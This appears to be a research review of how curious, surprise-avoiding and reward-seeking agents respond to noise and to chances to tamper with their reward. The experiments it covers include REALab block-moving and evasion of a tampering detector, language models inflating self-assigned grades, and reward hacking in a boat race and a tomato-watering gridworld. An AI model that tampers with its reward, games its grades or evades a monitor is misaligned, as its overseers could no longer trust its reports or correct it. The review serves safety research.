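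They define the value of information as the extra outside reward that an ideal learner could expect because of what it has observed. Watching random channels adds to the agent's history, but this information has no value if it does not help the agent get more outside reward. An agent that settles in front of the television is therefore reward hacking, because it maximises the sum of the bonus and the outside reward by giving up some of the outside reward.

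Even true information gain can mislead an agent by this standard. Lidayan and colleagues note that it may distract the agent in a world with many irrelevant things to learn.

Their solution is to give each history h a number φ(h), called its potential, and to pay only for changes in it:

bonus = γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

where γ is the usual discount for later rewards. Suppose the potential is 5 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.95. The agent gets 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 for walking up to the television. Each further step there costs 5 − 4.75 = 0.25. If it stays forever, the discounted cost adds up to 4.75, exactly cancelling what it gained. Leaving after one step costs 5, which is also worth 4.75 after discounting.

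In general, all the potentials cancel except the one at the start, which the agent cannot change. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a bonus never changes which learning algorithm is best over an agent's lifetime, and that no other form of bonus can guarantee this in every environment.

Most agents, however, learn a policy for episodes of limited length. The potential at the end of the episode then doesn't cancel, so an agent might still gain by finishing in front of the television. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. Eventually the potential can hardly rise any further, and from then on the policy that maximises the combined reward earns almost as much outside reward as possible. The proof also requires episodes of equal length, or an adjustment at the end of shorter ones. It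 doesn't establish how long the agent might be distracted before this point.

Prediction error does not meet these conditions, because it rises when the agent looks at the television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the current state, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The other is the best accuracy the dynamics model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which encourages the agent to learn.

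The test used a row of eight states with an outside reward at the far end. Near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between two neighbouring states. With a large enough curiosity bonus, the agent learned to watch the television and earned almost no outside reward. It estimated that turning back towards the television from the fourth state was better than going on. This estimate is more direct evidence of a preference for noise than a fall in test scores, although the agent learned its preference from experience and did not plan ahead. With the converted bonus, the agent found the outside reward faster than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it.

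Using a fixed set of examples also removes the incentive to forget and relearn, because regaining an earlier level of accuracy does not raise the best accuracy so far. But somebody has to choose the examples. Lidayan and colleagues suggest updating the set from time to time, perhaps with the examples the model predicts worst. If the agent is near a television, those could be mostly random pictures. The agent would not be rewarded for watching them indefinitely, but the set would no longer help it much in deciding what else to explore.

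The method has a more basic limit, which is that it needs an outside reward to protect. Without one, all behavior is equally good by the standard the theorem preserves, so the result gives no reason to expect useful exploration and cannot show that an agent driven only by curiosity, such as KL-KSA, would behave well. The method also would not stop an agent from falsifying its outside reward, because it leaves the agent's preference for that reward unchanged.

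### What the agents could do in these tests

In most of these experiments, the agent could trigger noise by taking an action that called up random pictures, colours or numbers, and several rewards based on learning performed well. But the noise nearly always came from an unchanging distribution, and no test included static whose average brightness the agent could change. In Joseph and colleagues' tests, the colours did stay the same until the agent triggered the next change, but the researchers did not test NDIGO, which could reward an agent for triggering each change.

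An agent that gets zero reward for noise also has no incentive to avoid it. The agent leaves the screen only while something else gives more reward, and in these tests it usually had plenty of other things to learn.

The experiments that came closest to letting the agent alter its observations were those where an action replaced everything it saw, as in the maze with CIFAR-10 pictures and the valley with random readings. With a delusion box, the agent could also choose what to see. It could show itself a simple pattern until it had learned it, then switch to another, and LPM would reward the improvement each time. LPM's dynamics model takes the agent's action as input, but it would still have to learn what picture each box program produces.

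None of the tests let agents build a lasting source of new observations. The closest was a task in which a robot arm rearranged three cubes, where CIG found more arrangements than any other method. But the cubes stayed where the arm left them and produced no new observations on their own. A machine that kept making new, learnable patterns would be a harder test, because LPM and CIG are both designed to reward learning such patterns, whether or not the agent built the machine.

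## Experiments with agents rewarded for correct predictions or for outside reward

The noisy-screen experiments concern curious agents. Ring and Orseau also argue that agents rewarded for correct predictions, or given reward from outside, will falsify their observations once they can. Researchers have trained agents similar to both kinds, some of which could avoid unwelcome observations or corrupt their own reward.

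### The dark-room problem

An agent rewarded for correct predictions may not need a delusion box, because it can go somewhere dark and stay there. The same problem comes up in neuroscience with the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising. Critics asked why, under this theory, animals would play and explore instead of sitting in the dark.

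Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that if surprise depended only on how often each sensation occurred, the best way to reduce it would be to block out all sensory data. The prediction-seeking agent does this when it sets its delusion box to show the same picture forever.

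Friston replies that surprise depends on the model used to make predictions. A dark room lowers H(s), the entropy of the sensations s, but the theory concerns H(s|m), the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with model m. An animal that has evolved to expect light and activity will find a dark room surprising and leave, while cave animals, which expect darkness, will stay. Clark worries that this makes the theory too flexible, since a suitable model can be found for almost any way of life.

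The reply also depends on how firmly the agent holds its expectations. If a model always gives light a 90% probability in any hour, each hour in the dark brings −log₂ 0.1 = 3.3 bits of surprise, while a world that really is lit 90% of the time brings an average of 0.47 bits an hour. Suppose instead that the model learns by counting, starting from nine lit hours and one dark one. After 90 hours in the dark, it gives darkness a probability of 91%, and the next dark hour brings only 0.14 bits. The surprise over those 90 hours adds up to about 41 bits, already less than the 42 bits expected in the lit world.

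Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has no inborn expectation of light, and its prior favours short programs, such as one that produces constant darkness. Friston's reply may explain why animals leave dark rooms, but it gives this agent no reason to leave one.

### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise. The reward is

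r = log p(s)

where s is the current state and p is a statistical model of the states the agent has seen so far in the episode. In a small version of *Tetris*, the model tracks how often each square of the board has held a block. A square that has been empty 95% of the time contributes ln 0.95 = −0.05 to the reward while it stays empty, and ln 0.05 = −3.0 if a block fills it.

SMiRL's reward measures familiarity, which is not quite the same as correct prediction. If a lamp alternated between on and off at each step, an agent rewarded for correct predictions would do well, because it could always predict the next state. A SMiRL agent would get about 1 bit of surprise per step from the same lamp, because each state occurs only half the time.

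Agents rewarded for correct predictions learned to clear rows almost perfectly in *Tetris* and stopped losing. In two scenes from the shooting game *Doom*, they learned to avoid fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another learned to stay on its pedestal while boxes flew at it. Agents with the ICM and RND curiosity rewards instead made increasingly varied piles of blocks in *Tetris* and jumped off the cliff.

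Berseth and colleagues explain this by the instability of these worlds. *Tetris* pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, so a passive agent sees one unfamiliar board after another. In a stable world, a surprise-minimising agent can avoid most surprise by doing very little. To check their explanation, they compared the entropy of the states visited by each agent with that of an agent acting at random. In one of the *Doom* scenes, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 43.1 and RND by only 0.3. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, which is more stable, SMiRL lowered it by 2.9 and RND raised it by 17.2.

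Instability was not always enough, however. The *Doom* and *Tetris* agents learned useful skills only after the researchers removed an easier way to avoid surprise. An appendix reports that the *Doom* agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable. In *Tetris*, an agent could end the game early by stacking pieces in a single tower, so the researchers made the episode continue on a fresh board after each loss.

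In another task, enemies chased the agent through a building with one safe room, and the doors leading to it moved between episodes. The researchers wanted the agent to retreat to this quiet room, but SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach it. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early on but much less later.

### Hiding and closing the door

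Berseth and colleagues did not give their agents a way to block or alter their own observations. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Information is Power* by testing agents with a limited view. One of their worlds had an empty room and a room with moving particles. An agent could see only a small area around itself and could permanently stop any particle it reached.

A SMiRL agent that treated its observations as the state of the world often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. This made its observations more predictable without changing how predictable the world was, much as a delusion box would for a prediction-seeking agent. But the agent's sensors still worked, and it would have seen the particles if it had gone back.

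Rhinehart and colleagues' agent, IC2, also tries to keep things familiar, but the things are its beliefs about the world, including the parts it cannot see. When a particle moves out of sight, those beliefs become uncertain, so the agent has a reason to find the particle and stop it, as it did in the experiments. This resembles Hibbard's proposal to base an agent's utility on a model of the world, and it has a similar weakness. If the model does not represent the particles, the agent has no reason to look for them. Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate exploring agent to collect the data the model needed. They also warn that, without safeguards, an agent like IC2 might trap or destroy living things to make them predictable.

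The same experiment included an agent rewarded for information gain about the present state. It found the particles and watched them but did not stop them. This is the closest match to Ring and Orseau's contrast, because the agents had the same limited view of the same rooms, and the information-seeking agent kept looking while the surprise-avoiding agent hid. However, the information-seeking agent was also attracted to unpredictable motion. In a *Doom* arena, it turned until it found a nearby monster and then kept the monster in view. Like an agent that keeps reshuffling a deck of cards, it could keep learning about the present state without learning any new rules.

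*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) describes an agent controlled by two policies that took turns, one seeking surprise and the other avoiding it. In one environment, a door separated a noisy room from a dark one. The surprise-avoiding policy first learned to go to the dark room. Later it also learned to close the door, which made it harder for the other policy to find anything surprising on its next turn. Closing the door changed what the agent would see later, but the policy had an opponent, unlike the prediction-seeking agent in the delusion box argument.

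### A reward the agent can move

The best-known simulations of reward-seeking agents come from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a 3D simulator in which the reward reaches the agent through physical objects. In the main version, the distance between two blocks represents the reward, so an agent that moves a block changes the reward it receives. The simulator records the true reward separately.

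Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this simulator to train agents to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
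|---|---|---|
| True reward, on a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward through the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a rough measure of accidental tampering. The agent rewarded through the blocks went straight to them and ignored the apples. Its tampering rate varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs but was still far above the accidental level. This is the result we would expect from Statement 1 of the delusion box argument. As in that argument, the agent corrupted its reward while its view of the rest of the world stayed accurate.

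The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering. It caught every case in tests on a separate agent, but an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In the last two rows, a simulated supervisor scored actions by their long-term merit, and the agent tried to maximise only its next score. An agent that received scores for its own actions tampered mainly when collecting apples brought it close to a block. It did not seek out chances to tamper, because it did not take later scores into account.

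Scoring the agent on an action chosen independently of the one it takes removes the remaining incentive to tamper. For example, a supervisor might give 1 point for collecting an apple and 0 for tampering, while tampering adds 100 to whatever score arrives. An agent scored on its own action gets 100 points for tampering and 1 for collecting. If the agent instead asks about an independently chosen action and tampers 10% of the time, asking about collecting earns an average of 1 + 10 = 11 points, while asking about tampering earns 0 + 10 = 10, so collecting still scores 1 point higher. The method relies on tampering affecting every score equally, which real tampering might not do.

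### Language models that grade themselves

In November 2025, Africa and Ting tested a simpler form of reward corruption, in which a language model grades its own answers. They proved that an action that always brings the maximum reward beats honest work that is less than perfect. The proof covers this case because the model can give itself a 1 however bad its answer is.

Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, its grade was the reward.

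Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition, compared with 0.55 in the honest condition. The models therefore overrated their summaries even when they gained nothing by it. The 0.55 may also reflect a strict measure of accuracy, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference and can give a good summary a low score.

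The difference of 0.37 is better evidence of the effect of reward, because the two conditions used the same grading prompt. Some of the difference may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades, since the selfgrade condition did not reward accuracy. Inflation was smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a model can corrupt its reward while still doing its task.

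### Repeating what was rewarded

Ring and Orseau's ideal agent uses the delusion box because it has inferred that the box exists and worked out what it would do. It could use the box to fake a reward without ever having received a fake reward before. The agents in these experiments could have learned to tamper in a much simpler way. Africa and Ting trained their models with REINFORCE, which changes the model's parameters θ after each round by

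Δθ = α(r − b) ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives response a in situation s, b is a running average of past rewards, and α sets the size of the change. A response that earns more than the average becomes more likely. If the average grade is 0.6 and the model happens to write a grade of 0.9, it becomes more likely to write 0.9 again. This can happen even if the model has no information that its grade is its reward and no goal of getting reward.

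Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes this point more generally in the online essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. A later note limits the argument to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO. The REALab agent that tampered most used a different method, which estimated the future reward from each action and usually chose the action with the highest estimate. It therefore chose actions for their expected reward, but it had learned those estimates from experience with the blocks.

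A recent experiment fits Turner's view. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on a boat race in which passing arrows earns points. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Their reward levelled off at about 22, out of an estimated maximum of about 50. They settled on the first profitable behaviour they found, whereas an agent planning to maximise its reward would have had reason to keep looking for a better one.

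The online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* includes an objection based on meta-learning, in which training produces a system that learns. Suppose an agent with a memory faces ten new levers in every episode, and only one gives reward. Training will favour an agent that tries the levers and returns to the one that rewarded it. In a new episode, this agent will look for reward from levers it has never pulled, even though its designers used an ordinary policy-gradient method. Agents that plan with a learned model are another exception, because they can compare the predicted rewards of actions before trying them. If the model included the device that delivers the reward, such an agent might discover through planning that it could tamper with the device.

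These arguments concern what training could produce. Direct evidence would require an agent that tampered without having been rewarded for it. The closest test uses a task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which connects the task with the delusion box. The agent has to water tomato plants, but its reward depends on how the plants look, and stepping onto a square with a bucket makes them all look watered.

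Çağatan and Zhao gave this task to four language models without training them on it. GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.3, but its true score was 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct received 5.0 on both measures. The prompts did not explain the goal, the reward or the bucket, so GPT-5-mini may have stepped onto the bucket square without understanding what it did. Its reward was also far below the estimated maximum of 55. In another task, a model mistook a square that could switch it off for something to collect, and walked into it.

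The difference between repeating and planning also complicates the comparison with curious agents. Moving a block in REALab can bring the same false reward every time, so training keeps strengthening the habit. A curious agent's reward for a particular trick usually shrinks as its model learns, and training may then weaken the habit even if the agent never understood that the trick was useless. The devices also differed, because the reward-seeking agents could change their reward directly, while the curious agents mostly had screens whose pictures they could not choose.
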